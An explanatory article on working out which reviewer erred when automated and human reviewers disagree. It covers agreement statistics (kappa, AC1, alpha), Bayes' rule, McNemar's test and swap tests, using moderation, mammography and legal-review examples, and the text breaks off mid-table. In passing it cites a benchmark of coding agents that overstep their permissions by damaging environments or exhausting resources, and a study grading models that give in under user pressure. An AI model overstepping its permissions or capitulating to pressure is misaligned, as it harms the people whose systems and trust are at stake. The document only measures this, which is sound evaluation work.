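# Attributing errors when automated and human reviewers disagree

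## What a disagreement between reviewers can mean

Hospitals, law firms, online platforms and research groups increasingly have both a machine and a person review the same items. Their verdicts usually match. When they differ, someone has to work out which one was wrong, if either was, to decide whether to fix the machine, retrain the people or rewrite the rules that both apply.

A breast-screening case from Bergen, Norway, shows how hard it can be to tell whether a disagreement reflects human error. In 2019 a 63-year-old woman had a screening mammogram, and the radiologists cleared it. In 2021 doctors found a non-invasive cancer, 15 mm across. Moshina, Larsen and colleagues (2026), in *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, ran an AI model on the 2019 images. The model gave the examination 10, the highest risk score on its scale, and marked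 the spot where the cancer was later found. Three experienced radiologists also reviewed the 2019 images, knowing where the cancer was, and still judged the clearance correct because they saw nothing at that spot that warranted calling the woman back.

The model was right that the woman would turn out to have cancer, but the panel judged that the images did not give a radiologist enough to act on, so the people made no mistake. A panel of radiologists can be wrong about this too. The case is also unusual among the 19 cancers that the panel classed as correct clearances, because it is the only one that the model had marked in the right place.

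### The possible explanations

When an automated reviewer flags an item and a human reviewer clears it, either may be wrong. They may also have worked from different evidence or instructions, in which case each verdict could be right given what that reviewer had. Or the rules may allow either verdict on that item.

Legal document review provides clear examples. Grossman and Cormack's *Inconsistent Responsiveness Determination in Document Review* (2012) examined documents from a mock lawsuit in which one side had to hand over everything about destroying, deleting or shredding evidence. One document plainly discussed shredding, but the first human reviewer had marked it irrelevant. Another used the phrase "rip it to shreds" as a figure of speech, and the first reviewer had marked it relevant, a mistake one would expect from a keyword search. A third discussed deleting redundant copies of some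 credit approval lists. Grossman and Cormack called it arguable because neither the request nor the written guidelines settled whether deleting a spare copy counts as destruction.

Reviewers can end up following different instructions even when they all start with the same briefing. In *Factors Affecting the Performance of Reviewers in a Large-Scale Technology-Assisted Review Project*, Harbison, Grossman and colleagues observed experienced barristers sorting documents for an Irish court case. In one review, a barrister was still marking at least 86% of each batch relevant long after a colleague had dropped to 3%. Harbison and colleagues concluded that in many cases like this, the reviewer who differed was not strictly wrong but had acquired a different idea of what relevance meant. In others, the reviewer had lost track of the criterion, even though it was in the briefing notes. The difference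 can be even greater between a machine and a person, because a classifier may receive the text of a single post while the moderator reads the whole conversation.

The answer form can create a disagreement. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three reasons why human ratings vary: people interpret the task differently, their attention lapses, and the form makes them pick one option when they think several are reasonable. Two reviewers who would both have ticked "either" can give opposite answers to a yes-or-no question.

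When two reviewers disagree on a yes-or-no question with a definite right answer, one of them must be right, but when there are more possible answers, both can be wrong. *Beyond Social Pressure* (2026) describes a task of grading whether a language model under pressure held its position, gave in partly or gave in completely. If the machine grader answers "held" and the person answers "gave in completely", the right answer may be "gave in partly", though in practice most of the disagreements there were between neighbouring grades. Both reviewers can also be wrong when the answer includes a location. Moshina and colleagues describe a 57-year-old woman whose 2018 mammogram the radiologists cleared and the AI model marked in the wrong place. The later panel found an obvious mass at the true site. The model's mark counts as a detection if the verdicts are scored as yes or no, but if they are scored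 by location, both the model and the radiologists missed the mass.

### The table of verdicts

In a hypothetical example, an online platform bans threats of violence. A machine and a human moderator each review the same 10,000 posts and mark every post as a threat or not a threat.

| | Person: yes | Person: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Machine: yes** | 400 | 300 | 700 |
| **Machine: no** | 100 | 9,200 | 9,300 |
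| **Total** | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

Both reviewers flagged 400 of the 10,000 posts, and both cleared 9,200. The machine alone flagged 300, and the person alone flagged 100. The reviewers agreed on 9,600 posts, or 96%, and disagreed on 400.

A *machine reviewer* is any automated system that gives a verdict on an item, such as a classifier, a language model that grades answers or a suite of software tests. The *human reviewer* is the person or team whose verdict is compared with the machine's. Either can make two kinds of mistake. A *miss* is a failure to flag an item that deserved it, as when the moderator passes "I know where you park, see you tonight". A *false alarm* is a flag on an item that didn't deserve one, as when the classifier flags "this exam is going to kill me". An *arguable case*, which "Somebody ought to teach him a lesson" might be, is one where informed, careful reviewers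 could reasonably give either verdict under the written rules.

To say how many mistakes each reviewer made, one needs a *reference answer*: the best available determination of the truth, reached independently of both reviewers. For a suspicious mammogram it might be a biopsy. For the posts it might be the decision of three senior moderators who read each conversation in full. Suppose that such answers existed for all 10,000 posts, and that none of the posts was arguable:

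| Machine | Person | Posts | Threats | Not threats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 400 | 360 | 40 |
| yes | no | 300 | 150 | 150 |
| no | yes | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| no | no | 9,200 | 30 | 9,170 |
| **Total** | | **10,000** | **600** | **9,400** |

The *base rate* is the share of all items that deserve a flag. Here it is 600 in 10,000, or 6%. *Sensitivity* is the share of those items that a reviewer flags. The machine caught 510 of the 600 threats (85%) and the person caught 420 (70%). *Specificity* is the share of the remaining items that a reviewer correctly leaves unflagged. The machine left 9,210 of the other 9,400 posts unflagged (98%) and the person left 9,320 (99%). So the machine catches more threats but also raises more false alarms. On the 400 disputed posts, the machine was right 190 times and the person 210 times.

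The last two columns are unknown at the start of an investigation. Filling in even part of them takes an *adjudicator*, meaning the person, panel, test or model that decides which verdict was right. *Blinding* means not telling a reviewer or adjudicator who gave which verdict, for instance by labelling the two verdicts A and B in random order. A *seeded case* is an item with a known answer placed among ordinary ones without the reviewer knowing which it is, such as a confirmed threat added to the moderator's queue. *Discrepant resolution* is a shortcut in which only the disputed items (here, 400 posts) go to the adjudicator and the agreements (the other 9,600) are treated as correct.

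### Accuracy and agreement

Measuring a machine's accuracy requires a reference answer, since comparing it with another fallible reviewer shows only how often the two agree. People confuse accuracy with agreement because both are calculated the same way.

The US Food and Drug Administration's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) distinguishes a medical test's accuracy from its agreement with another imperfect test. In one example, 51 of 220 patients have the condition. A new test detects 44 of the 51, so its sensitivity is 86.3%. An older, imperfect test labels 44 patients positive, some incorrectly, and the new test also labels 40 of those patients positive, or 90.9%. The agency recommends calling the second figure "positive percent agreement" and keeping the word "sensitivity" for comparisons with a reference standard, its term for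 a reference answer. The two tests agree on 211 of the 220 patients, but both are wrong on 7 of those 211.

In the invented example, a platform that took its moderator's verdicts as the truth would calculate the machine's sensitivity as 400 out of 500, or 80%, when it is actually 85%. It would also record a false alarm for each of the 300 posts that only the machine flagged, although half of them are threats that the moderator missed. It would record a success for each of the 70 posts that both reviewers got wrong.

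Poor agreement is as hard to interpret as good agreement, because a machine that is either much better or much worse than a person will often disagree with that person. According to the FDA, no statistical method can distinguish these cases from the comparison alone.

Grossman and Cormack made the same point with a game. They showed eleven people, most of them well-known lawyers or judges, 25 drawings of the letter T and asked them to judge, without a ruler, which were taller than they were wide. Height and width differed by more than 5% in every drawing, so each had a definite answer. Two players agreed on all 25 because both decided that none was taller than it was wide, and both scored 64%. The best player scored 96% but never agreed with anyone on more than 92% of the drawings. Someone who saw only the agreement rates could not have identified the best player, and might well have concluded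 that there were no definite answers.

### Where the problem arises

In AI evaluation, developers often use one language model to grade another's outputs and check the grader against human ratings. In content moderation, *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026) reports that a language model's labels differed from human ones on 1,066 texts, or 13.6%, most often because the model labeled a text as hate speech and the human did not. Disagreements also arise when software helps lawyers select documents to give the other side in a lawsuit, and when researchers screen titles and abstracts for a systematic review.

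Some of the largest counts of disagreements come from medical imaging. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) followed a German programme in which software alerted radiologists when they had just read a scan as unsuspicious but the AI model rated it highly suspicious. Radiologists saw 2,233 such alerts and accepted 1,077, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. Another 8,032 scans went to a conference of radiologists even though the software had tagged them as normal, and 20 of the women scanned had cancer. The software and the radiologists therefore each caught cancers that the other had missed. These counts are not error rates, though, because a rejected alert usually isn't followed by a biopsy that could show whether the rejection was correct.

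### Why the human verdict usually counts as the truth

There was good reason for the habit. Older automated methods for classifying text counted words or matched them against dictionaries, and nobody thought of that as reading. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) explain in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* that researchers therefore checked these methods against human labels and attributed any mismatch to the algorithm. Human verdicts are also often the only others available, and some legal rules presume them correct.

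That reasoning is weaker for current models. Nakamura and colleagues had 13 language models and three human coders apply the same written rules to texts from 14 political science studies. All but the oldest model agreed with the humans about as well as the humans agreed with one another. In the studies with more reliable human coding, the models' average agreement with one human fell from about 0.89 on texts where the other two humans agreed to 0.66 on texts where those two disagreed. This suggests that much of the disagreement comes from the texts or the rules. When the researchers rewrote one vague set of rules, agreement among the humans rose from 0.27 to 0.64 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The human coders were the three researchers, who had not trained together, so a practised team might set a higher standard for the models to match.

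People also miss relevant studies. *Understanding LLMs in Title-Abstract Screening* (2026) describes one that both human screeners overlooked and both models flagged. The people in such cases changed their minds after reading a model's reasoning, so they were not judging blind. In *Charting the Growth of Social-Physical HRI (spHRI)* (2026), a second check of papers flagged by small language models found 39 relevant ones that the first human pass had missed. That pass used a single screener per paper, which is a fairly weak human standard.

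A panel of people may not treat a colleague and a machine equally either. Diagnostic Imaging's *AI-Initiated Recalls After Screening Mammography Demonstrate Higher PPV for Breast Cancer* covers a study of nearly 55,000 women. After discussion, radiologists chose recall for 14.8% of the scans that one radiologist had flagged and 4.6% of those that the software had flagged. Yet a higher share of the recalls that began with the software turned out to be cancer. The radiologists may have held the software's flags to a stricter standard, but the same pattern would appear if most of those flags were poor and easy to dismiss.

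None of this makes the machine the better default. *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (2025) acknowledges that its "accuracy" scores measure agreement with human annotators, and it re-checks some of the models' supposed errors. The annotators were wrong in 10 of 35 cases for one model and 13 of 31 for another. The models were wrong in most of the re-checked cases, and the re-check did not cover cases where model and annotator agreed.

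Finding out who erred therefore requires an investigation, and the order of the steps matters. The investigator starts with the table, because the counts show which kind of disagreement is most common. The next step is to check that both reviewers judged the same item under the same rules, since adjudicating a disagreement caused by different instructions wastes time. The investigator then chooses which cases to review again, including some agreements, and has an adjudicator decide the right answers. Testing the human review and the machine for known causes of failure is worthwhile only after that. Adjudicators also make mistakes, so the investigator has to allow for those before giving the result to anyone who will act on it.

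## Reading the table of agreements and disagreements

The four counts are available as soon as both reviewers have finished, before anyone has looked at the disputed items. They show how often the reviewers disagree and in which direction. Someone who also roughly knows the base rate and each reviewer's error rates can work out which reviewer is more likely to be right in each kind of dispute. But the statistics people usually calculate from the table give odd results when one verdict is rare, as it often is in screening and moderation.

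### The running example

From here on, the example is another invented batch of 10,000 posts, with a different machine and moderator. Threats are rarer than before, with a base rate of 2%, so 200 posts are threats. The machine has 95% sensitivity and 97% specificity. The moderator has 80% sensitivity and 99.5% specificity.

Their errors are independent. In other words, the machine is no more likely to miss a threat that the person missed than any other threat, and the same goes for false alarms on harmless posts. Both reviewers therefore catch 0.95 × 0.80 × 200 = 152 threats, and both miss 0.05 × 0.20 × 200 = 2. The other cells follow in the same way, rounded to whole posts:

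| Machine | Person | Posts | Threats | Not threats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 153 | 152 | 1 |
| yes | no | 331 | 38 | 293 |
| no | yes | 56 | 8 | 48 |
| no | no | 9,460 | 2 | 9,458 |
| **Total** | | **10,000** | **200** | **9,800** |

An investigator starts with only the "Posts" column. Each of the 387 disputed posts involves exactly one mistake, so the reviewers made at least 387 mistakes between them, and one of them made at least 194. The machine flagged 484 posts and the person 209.

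Not much else follows from the counts alone. They would be the same if the machine were always right, with 484 threats of which the person caught only 153, or if the person were always right, with 209 threats and 331 false alarms from the machine. Because the four counts add up to a known total, they supply only three independent numbers. Even if the reviewers' errors are independent, there are five unknowns: the base rate and each reviewer's sensitivity and specificity. Statistical models can estimate all five only with further assumptions or data.

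### Overall, positive and negative agreement

*Overall agreement* is the share of items on which the two verdicts match. Here it is 9,613 out of 10,000, or 96%, and nearly all of it comes from posts that both reviewers cleared.

*Positive percent agreement* is the share of the items flagged by one reviewer that the other also flagged. *Negative percent agreement* is the same calculation for cleared items. The machine flagged 153 of the 209 posts the person flagged, a positive agreement of 73%, and cleared 9,460 of the 9,791 posts the person cleared, a negative agreement of 97%. The person flagged 153 of the 484 posts the machine flagged, a positive agreement of 32%. Because the result depends on whose verdicts are used as the comparison, the FDA recommends stating which reviewer's were. It also asks for confidence intervals, which matter here because the 73% is based on 209 posts and has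 a 95% interval of about 67% to 79%.

Overall agreement can hide large differences between reviewers. In one of the FDA's examples, two new tests each agree with an older test on 552 of 572 patients, or 96.5%, but the first has a positive agreement of 67.8% and the second 97.6%. For this reason, the agency discourages reporting overall agreement on its own.

All of these measures also change with the base rate. The FDA quadruples the number of healthy patients in its 220-patient example without changing either test. Overall agreement rises from 95.9% to 97.5%, but positive agreement falls from 90.9% to 76.8% because the older test now raises four times as many false alarms, which the new test rarely repeats.

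### Cohen's kappa when one verdict is rare

Two reviewers who ignored the posts and flagged at random would still agree on many of them. *Cohen's kappa* is an attempt to correct for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is how often the verdicts would match if each reviewer kept their own flagging rate but chose posts at random. The machine flags 4.84% of posts and the person 2.09%. They would both flag a post 0.0484 × 0.0209 = 0.1% of the time and both clear it 0.9516 × 0.9791 = 93.2% of the time, so expected agreement is 93.3%. Observed agreement, calculated from the unrounded counts, is 96.14%. Kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, is (0.9614 − 0.9327) / (1 − 0.9327), or about 0.43.

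When reviewers rarely flag posts, they agree so often by chance that their actual agreement can be only slightly higher. In this example, each extra percentage point of disagreement lowers kappa by about 0.15. If 30% of the posts were threats and the reviewers kept the same sensitivity and specificity, the agreement expected by chance would be only 60%, and each extra point of disagreement would lower kappa by about 0.025. Overall agreement would fall to 91%, but kappa would rise to 0.77.

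Researchers call this the kappa paradox. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark of coding agents that overstep their permissions, gives an example. A language model, Gemini-3-Flash, judged the agents' behaviour. Its kappa with human annotators was 0.85 for one type of violation, involving reading files, but −0.01 and −0.02 for two rare types, damaging the system environment and exhausting its resources, even though raw agreement on those two was high. The paper attributes the low values mostly to the rarity of those violations.

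That explanation is correct, but it doesn't rule out errors by the judge. Kappa for two reviewers is negative only if the number of joint flags times the number of joint clearances is smaller than the product of the two disagreement counts. When joint clearances vastly outnumber disagreements, a negative kappa means that the reviewers almost never flagged the same item. A low kappa on a rare verdict can therefore indicate poor agreement on the cases of interest, but it can also rest on too few cases to support any conclusion.

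### What AC1 and alpha change

*Gwet's AC1* uses the same formula as kappa but calculates expected agreement differently. If *q* is the average of the two flagging rates, expected agreement is 2*q*(1 − *q*), which never exceeds 0.5 and shrinks towards zero as flags become rare. In the running example, *q* is 3.5%, expected agreement is 6.7% and AC1 is 0.96.

*Krippendorff's alpha* is one minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. It handles any number of reviewers, missing verdicts and ordered scales such as one to five stars. With two reviewers, yes-or-no verdicts and many items, it is almost identical to kappa, except that it pools the two reviewers' flagging rates. It is 0.42 here, so it does not reduce the problem of rare verdicts.

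Some experimental evidence favours AC1. In *Interrater reliability estimators tested against true interrater reliabilities*, Zhao, Feng and colleagues (2022) had more than 300 people judge the lengths of bars online, so every answer was either right or wrong. They resampled the answers into 384 sessions of 100 paired judgements. True reliability was almost the same in sessions where the right answers were split 50–50 (0.55) as in sessions where they were split 99–1 (0.56). Average kappa fell from 0.37 to 0.04 between the two, and alpha fell similarly, while AC1 rose slightly from 0.59 to 0.62. Simple percent agreement tracked true reliability best of all.

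"True reliability" in that experiment meant agreement minus an allowance for lucky guesses, over all the bars. An investigator usually cares more about whether the reviewers pick out the same few threats, and AC1 is poor at showing that. Consider a machine that never flags anything:

| | Running example | Same reviewers, base rate 30% | Machine that never flags, base rate 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall agreement | 96% | 91% | 98% |
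| Positive agreement with the person | 73% | 94% | 0% |
| Kappa | 0.43 | 0.77 | 0 |
| Alpha | 0.42 | 0.77 | −0.01 |
| AC1 | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

The useless machine beats the real one on both overall agreement and AC1.

Advice differs on which statistic to use. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* recommends an alternative to kappa, such as AC1, once one outcome makes up more than 60% of cases. *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) relays the objection that replacing kappa with AC1 changes the underlying model of chance, so the new number measures something different. "Chance" in these formulas is always an assumption about how reviewers would behave if they weren't really agreeing, and nobody observes that behavior directly.

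The verbal labels attached to kappa don't help much either. On the common scale by Landis and Koch, 0.43 counts as "moderate" and anything above 0.80 as "almost perfect". *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* points out that Landis and Koch acknowledged the cut-offs were arbitrary. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns against applying the labels to AC1.

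If a single coefficient is needed, it seems best to print the four counts beside it. *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?* (2026) uses AC1 because relevant papers are rare, but also reports "lost evidence", the number and percentage of relevant studies that a model wrongly excluded. A model that excluded every paper would have a high AC1 despite losing all the relevant studies.

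### Who is probably right in each kind of disagreement

None of these coefficients shows which reviewer made the mistake. *Bayes' rule*, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, can give the odds that each reviewer was wrong, but it requires estimates of the base rate and of both reviewers' sensitivity and specificity, which might come from an earlier audit.

When the machine flags a post and the person clears it, the machine is probably wrong. Before either verdict, the odds that the post is a threat are 2 to 98, or 0.0204. The machine flags 95% of threats and 3% of harmless posts, so its flag multiplies the odds by 0.95/0.03, or 31.7. The person clears 20% of threats and 99.5% of harmless posts, so the clearance multiplies them by 0.20/0.995, or 0.201. The resulting odds are 0.13, a probability of about 11%. This matches the table, where 38 of the 331 posts with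 these verdicts are threats.

For a post that only the person flagged, the odds that it is a threat are 0.0204 × (0.05/0.97) × (0.80/0.005) = 0.168, or a 14% chance. The machine cleared the post, so it is right in 86% of these cases.

In both kinds of dispute, the reviewer who said "no" is probably right because threats are so rare. With the same two reviewers and a base rate of 30%, the one who said "yes" is probably right. The machine is then right 73% of the time when it alone says yes, and only 22% of the time when it alone says no. A flag raised only by the machine is more likely to be right than wrong once the base rate exceeds about 14%.

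This matters for anyone who tests reviewers on a collection with extra positive cases, as is common when real ones are scarce. A team could find that most of the machine's lone flags in the test are correct, tell its moderators to defer to them, and then find that about nine in ten are false alarms in the live queue. As a rough guide to what happens at a low base rate, about 9% of the software's alerts in the German mammography programme led to a cancer diagnosis, though some of the rejected alerts may also have been right.

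Being right in most disputes also doesn't make someone the better reviewer. In the running example, the person is right on 301 of the 387 disputed posts but catches only 160 of the 200 threats, while the machine catches 190. The posts that only the machine flagged include 38 threats and 293 false alarms, or nearly eight false alarms per extra threat. Whether catching those threats justifies the false alarms depends on how much harm a missed threat does, which no agreement statistic takes into account.

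The weakest assumption here is that the two reviewers make errors independently. Reviewers often make mistakes on the same hard cases, such as threats written in slang. Suppose that of the machine's 10 misses, the person also missed 8 instead of 2, with both sensitivities unchanged. The machine would then be right on 96% of the posts that only the person flagged, up from 86%. The four counts would be about 159, 325, 50 and 9,466, which an investigator could hardly tell apart from the original ones. The Bayes calculation helps an investigator decide what to expect and where to look first, but it can't show who was right on any individual post.

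### Agreement between two people

A machine's agreement with a person should be compared with the agreement between two people on the same items and under the same rules. The kappa of 0.43 is well below 1, but two moderators as accurate as the one in the example, with independent errors, would disagree on about 162 posts and have a kappa of 0.61. Even a machine that never made a mistake would reach only 0.78 with this moderator, because the moderator's own errors would count as disagreements.

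*EUDAIMONIA* (2026) makes this comparison for a language model that judges whether other models' responses break a rule. The judge agreed with human annotators in 86.7% of 180 comparisons (kappa 0.71), and the annotators agreed with one another in 88.9% of 90 (kappa 0.76). If the annotators had agreed with one another in two fewer comparisons, the two percentages would have been equal, so the difference is too small to show that the judge is less consistent with people than they are with each other.

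Similar average agreement can still hide a problem with the automated judge. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues, 2026), a model classified how chatbots respond when a user challenges their answer. One question was whether the chatbot maintained, softened, dropped or replaced its claim. Kappa was 0.52 between the judge and a person and 0.54 between two people, which Alnasser and colleagues took to suggest that much of the difficulty comes from the fine distinctions rather than the judge. But on responses where both people gave the same answer, the judge matched them only 44.9% of the time. Merging the four options into keeping or dropping the claim raised that figure to 85.2%. The judge seems to draw the line between neighbouring options in a different place than both people do, which could be corrected.

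Another mistake is to compare a model with a panel's combined rating but compare people with one another individually. A combined rating is easier to match because it averages out personal quirks. In *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, He, Shan and colleagues (2026) re-examined three benchmarks in which models rate software code and its documentation. On code readability, a model's alpha with the median of nine students was 0.28, while alpha among the students was 0.23, so the model appeared to be better than a person. Scoring each student against the median of the other eight raised the human figure to 0.40. The best model judges from the original studies all scored below humans measured this way when all items were included, though the gap for readability could be due to chance.

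He and colleagues also tested the effect of selecting items that people dispute. On code summaries that three people all rated differently, GPT-4-turbo had an alpha of 0.41 to 0.45 with the median rating, while the people had an alpha of roughly zero with one another. The researchers then put a person in the model's place and used the other two people's disagreement to choose the summaries. That person gained an even larger apparent lead than the model did on the same summaries. The lead comes from the selection, since people will agree poorly on summaries chosen because they disagreed about them. An investigator who wants to compare a machine with moderators on hard posts should have one group of moderators identify the posts and a separate group provide the baseline.

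Agreement also depends on which people the model is compared with. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, compared one model's scores for 1,600 summaries with those of two human panels. The correlation was 0.43 to 0.61 with three experts and 0.03 to 0.07 with five crowdworkers. Each panel's combined ratings were reliable, so noise does not explain the gap. The experts predicted the crowdworkers' ratings no better than the model did. A platform that tests its automated reviewer against trained moderators therefore can't assume it will agree as well with contractors or with users who report posts.

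### Agreement of the machine with itself

The other baseline comes from running the machine twice on the same items with the same settings, because language models can give different verdicts on identical input. Wherever the two runs differ on a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them must disagree with the person. If the runs differed on 200 of the 10,000 posts, those posts would account for an average of 100 disagreements per run. Looking for a systematic cause behind each of these would waste effort, since rerunning the machine might remove the disagreement.

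High self-agreement rules out only this explanation. A machine can repeat the same mistake every time. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) found that two small models nearly always repeated their scores, but those scores correlated only weakly with human ratings.

### McNemar's test

In the running example the machine alone flagged 331 posts and the person alone flagged 56. *McNemar's test* checks whether a split like this is more lopsided than chance would produce if each disputed post were equally likely to go either way. It ignores the agreements and uses only the two disagreement counts:

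(331 − 56)² / (331 + 56) = 195

Any value above 3.84 is significant at the usual 5% level, so the machine clearly flags more readily than the person. It may catch more threats, raise more false alarms, or both. At a base rate of 30%, the counts would be 779 and 154, and the test would again show that the machine flags more, but now most of the flags it alone raised would be correct.

A non-significant difference doesn't show that two reviewers agree. If each reviewer had flagged 200 posts that the other hadn't, the test statistic would be zero despite 400 disagreements. The test also has little power when disagreements are few. With only five, even a five-to-zero split isn't significant at the 5% level, because a split that one-sided would occur by chance 6.25% of the time. *PersonalAI 2.0* (2026) compares a language model's grades with human grades in 15 settings, finds no significant difference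 in 14, and treats this as validating the model as a grader. The paper's average raw agreement of 0.95 and kappa of 0.88 are better evidence for its grader than the test is.

McNemar's test can compare accuracy if reference answers are available. *Judging the Judges* (2026) marks each verdict on 400 items right or wrong against a known answer, then tests whether one way of prompting a judge is right more often than another. It estimates that a significant result would take roughly 40 to 50 items on which one method is right and the other wrong. In the running example, only the machine was right on 86 posts and only the person was right on 301. The test would show that the person makes fewer mistakes in total, counting a missed threat and a false alarm as equally bad.

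## Ruling out disagreements that are nobody's error

Before anyone rereads the 387 disputed posts in the running example, the investigator can check whether the automated and human reviewers read the same text and applied the same rules. Most such mismatches show up in logs, settings and instructions.

### Checking that both reviewers judged the same thing

| What to compare | How it could cause a dispute | Where to look |
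|---|---|---|
| Version | The author edits a post after the machine scores it and before the moderator opens it | Timestamps and stored copies of the text |
| Amount | The machine reads only the first part of a long post | Length limits in the machine's settings |
| Context | The moderator sees the whole thread and the machine sees one post | The machine's actual input and the moderator's screen |
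| Rule | The platform updates the moderators' manual but not the machine's prompt | Dated copies of both |
| Threshold | The machine flags possible threats and the moderator flags only probable ones | The machine's cut-off and each reviewer's flagging rate |
| Answer format | The machine gives a verdict on each post and the moderator gives one on the thread | The two answer forms |

*What Majority Labels Hide* (Bazaid and Zubiaga, 2026) reports both length limits and missing context in a comparison of several models with human judgements of sexism. The study used 6,731 comments from YouTube, written in the Arabic dialects of Egypt, Morocco and Saudi Arabia. Three people who spoke the dialect natively labelled each comment. Two of the models could read at most 256 tokens (words or pieces of words), so 1–4% of comments were too long for them to read whole. No model received a description of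 the video a comment appeared under. Of the 14 sexist comments that the four strongest systems all missed, six were sexist only in light of the video or the surrounding thread.

Rules are harder to compare, because reviewers may follow criteria that nobody wrote down. In *DSArena* (2026), people and language models chose between reports by AI data-science agents. The models gave more weight to statistical justification, while the people gave more to visual clarity and presentation. If the only instruction is to pick the better report, both have followed it. Software tests can cause the same problem by enforcing a requirement missing from the written task.

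Two reviewers can also agree on which items are worse but use different cut-offs. The three Moroccan annotators in Bazaid and Zubiaga's study labelled between 33% and 55% of the same comments sexist, although each scored at least 95% on test comments with clear answers. In the running example, the machine flags 484 of the 10,000 posts and the person flags 209, so they would disagree on at least 275 even if they ranked every post identically. An investigator can raise the machine's cut-off until it also flags 209 posts, which leaves only the disagreements about the posts themselves. The disagreements that disappear came from the difference in cut-offs, and whoever set the machine's original cut-off may have accepted extra false alarms on purpose.

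The answer format matters most when answers can differ in how much they cover or where they begin and end. In *Variations in Assessor Agreement in Due Diligence*, Roegiest and McNulty (2019) had nine lawyers look for five topics in 50 contracts. The lawyers mostly agreed on where the relevant passages were but not entirely on where each passage began and ended. They would look more consistent if they had to say only whether a contract contained the topic. Similarly, lawyers often give an email and its attachments a single verdict. A machine that scores each file separately will then disagree with them about an irrelevant covering email with a relevant attachment, even if it scores both files correctly.

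### The swap test

Finding a mismatch doesn't show that it caused the disagreement. The *swap test* checks this by giving each reviewer the other's materials. Suppose the machine flagged the post "You're dead when I get home" and the moderator cleared it. The moderator had also seen the previous post, in which the author's sister admits to eating the last of the birthday cake. The investigator gives the machine the whole thread and gives a moderator only the single line. If the machine now clears the post and this moderator flags it, the missing thread explains the disagreement, and each verdict was reasonable given what the reviewer saw. The platform may still have removed a harmless joke, but the remedy is to send the machine whole threads rather than retrain either reviewer.

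A moderator who has already read the thread can't forget it, so the second half of the test needs a colleague with the same training. Neither reviewer should see the other's verdict. In *Faster, better, cheaper legal document review, pipe dream or reality?*, Barnett and Godjevac repeat a warning from medical coding research that reviewers are more likely to approve a choice they are shown than to make the same choice independently.

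The investigator also needs to rerun some items with the original materials for comparison. If the machine changes 20% of its verdicts when given the thread and 15% when given only the original materials, the thread accounts for few of the changes. When several things differ, swapping them one at a time shows which matter. The rerun should also include some posts on which the reviewers agreed, because new material can create disagreements as well as remove them.

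If neither verdict changes, the reviewers really disagree about the same item, and the item goes on to the next stage. If only one verdict changes, the result is harder to interpret. A moderator who clears "You're dead when I get home" without seeing the thread has guessed from the wording that it is a joke, and perhaps the machine should have too.

Bazaid and Zubiaga ran roughly half of a swap test on the rule. They had the language model GPT-5.6 Terra label 1,347 comments under both a general definition of sexism, which covered men and women, and the annotators' own, which covered only women. With the annotators' definition, the number of comments the model called sexist against the majority verdict fell from about 270 to 235, or 13%. Criticism of men almost disappeared from the false alarms that they examined. But most of the disagreements remained, many of them about religious advice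 on modest dress, so the definition was not the main cause. The model did not receive the borderline examples in the annotators' guidelines, though, so a fuller swap might have removed more.

Giving people the same detailed instructions doesn't guarantee agreement either. In *Effect of written instructions on assessor agreement* (Webber, Toth and Desamito, 2012), two people judged legal documents, some from a general description of the topic and others from detailed guidelines. The guidelines did not significantly increase agreement. But Nakamura and colleagues more than doubled agreement among three coders by rewriting one vague set of rules. Better wording probably helps most when the old wording caused the disagreement, but both studies used too few people to confirm this.

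### Three-way coding

Someone then sorts the remaining disputes by whether the answer is clearly yes, clearly no, or arguable. Grossman and Cormack called a document clearly relevant only if they saw no reasonable argument that it fell outside the request and the written guidelines, and clearly irrelevant only if they saw no reasonable argument that it fell inside. They called everything else arguable.

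*Inconsistent Assessment of Responsiveness in E-Discovery* (Grossman and Cormack, 2011), an earlier version of the study, reproduces some of the documents. One request covered anything about football or gambling on it, but its guidelines excluded jokes about football unless they referred to a specific player, team or game. A contract lawyer marked an email reading "You owe $80 for fantasy football" as irrelevant, although it is clearly relevant. In another email, the sender teased the recipient about watching "that manly Monday night Football". People could argue over whether this is a joke and whether it refers to a specific game.

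Reviewers' reasons can help separate errors from legitimate disagreements. In *VariErr NLI* (2024), annotators labeled how one sentence bears on the truth of another, explained their labels, and later judged whether those explanations held up. If a moderator rejects their own explanation a week later, the original verdict was probably a slip. If two moderators gave opposite verdicts and both stand by their reasons, the case is more likely to be arguable, though one of them may have misunderstood the rule.

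### The TREC 2009 study

The documents in Grossman and Cormack's study came from the 2009 Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a project of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Participating teams searched a collection for documents relevant to seven requests in a mock lawsuit. Law students and contract lawyers then reviewed a sample of 49,285 documents, about 7,000 per request, and marked each as relevant or not. The teams could appeal any verdict, and had reason to, because the final verdicts determined their scores. For each request, a senior lawyer who had written the guidelines decided the appeals.

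The teams appealed 2,976 verdicts, or 6%, and the senior lawyers upheld 2,652 of these appeals, or 89%. They overturned 29% of the first reviewers' "relevant" verdicts but only 2.6% of their "not relevant" ones. The rows of a table in the 2011 version add up to slightly different totals, 47,299 documents and 2,970 appeals. Both sets of figures give 2,652 successful appeals, so the difference hardly affects the findings.

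Grossman and Cormack expected most of the overturned verdicts to concern borderline documents. To check, they took up to 50 overturned verdicts in each direction for each request, about 620 in all, and one of them reread each document:

| Change made by the senior lawyer | Senior lawyer clearly right | Arguable | Senior lawyer clearly wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Not relevant" to "relevant" | 88% | 8% | 4% |
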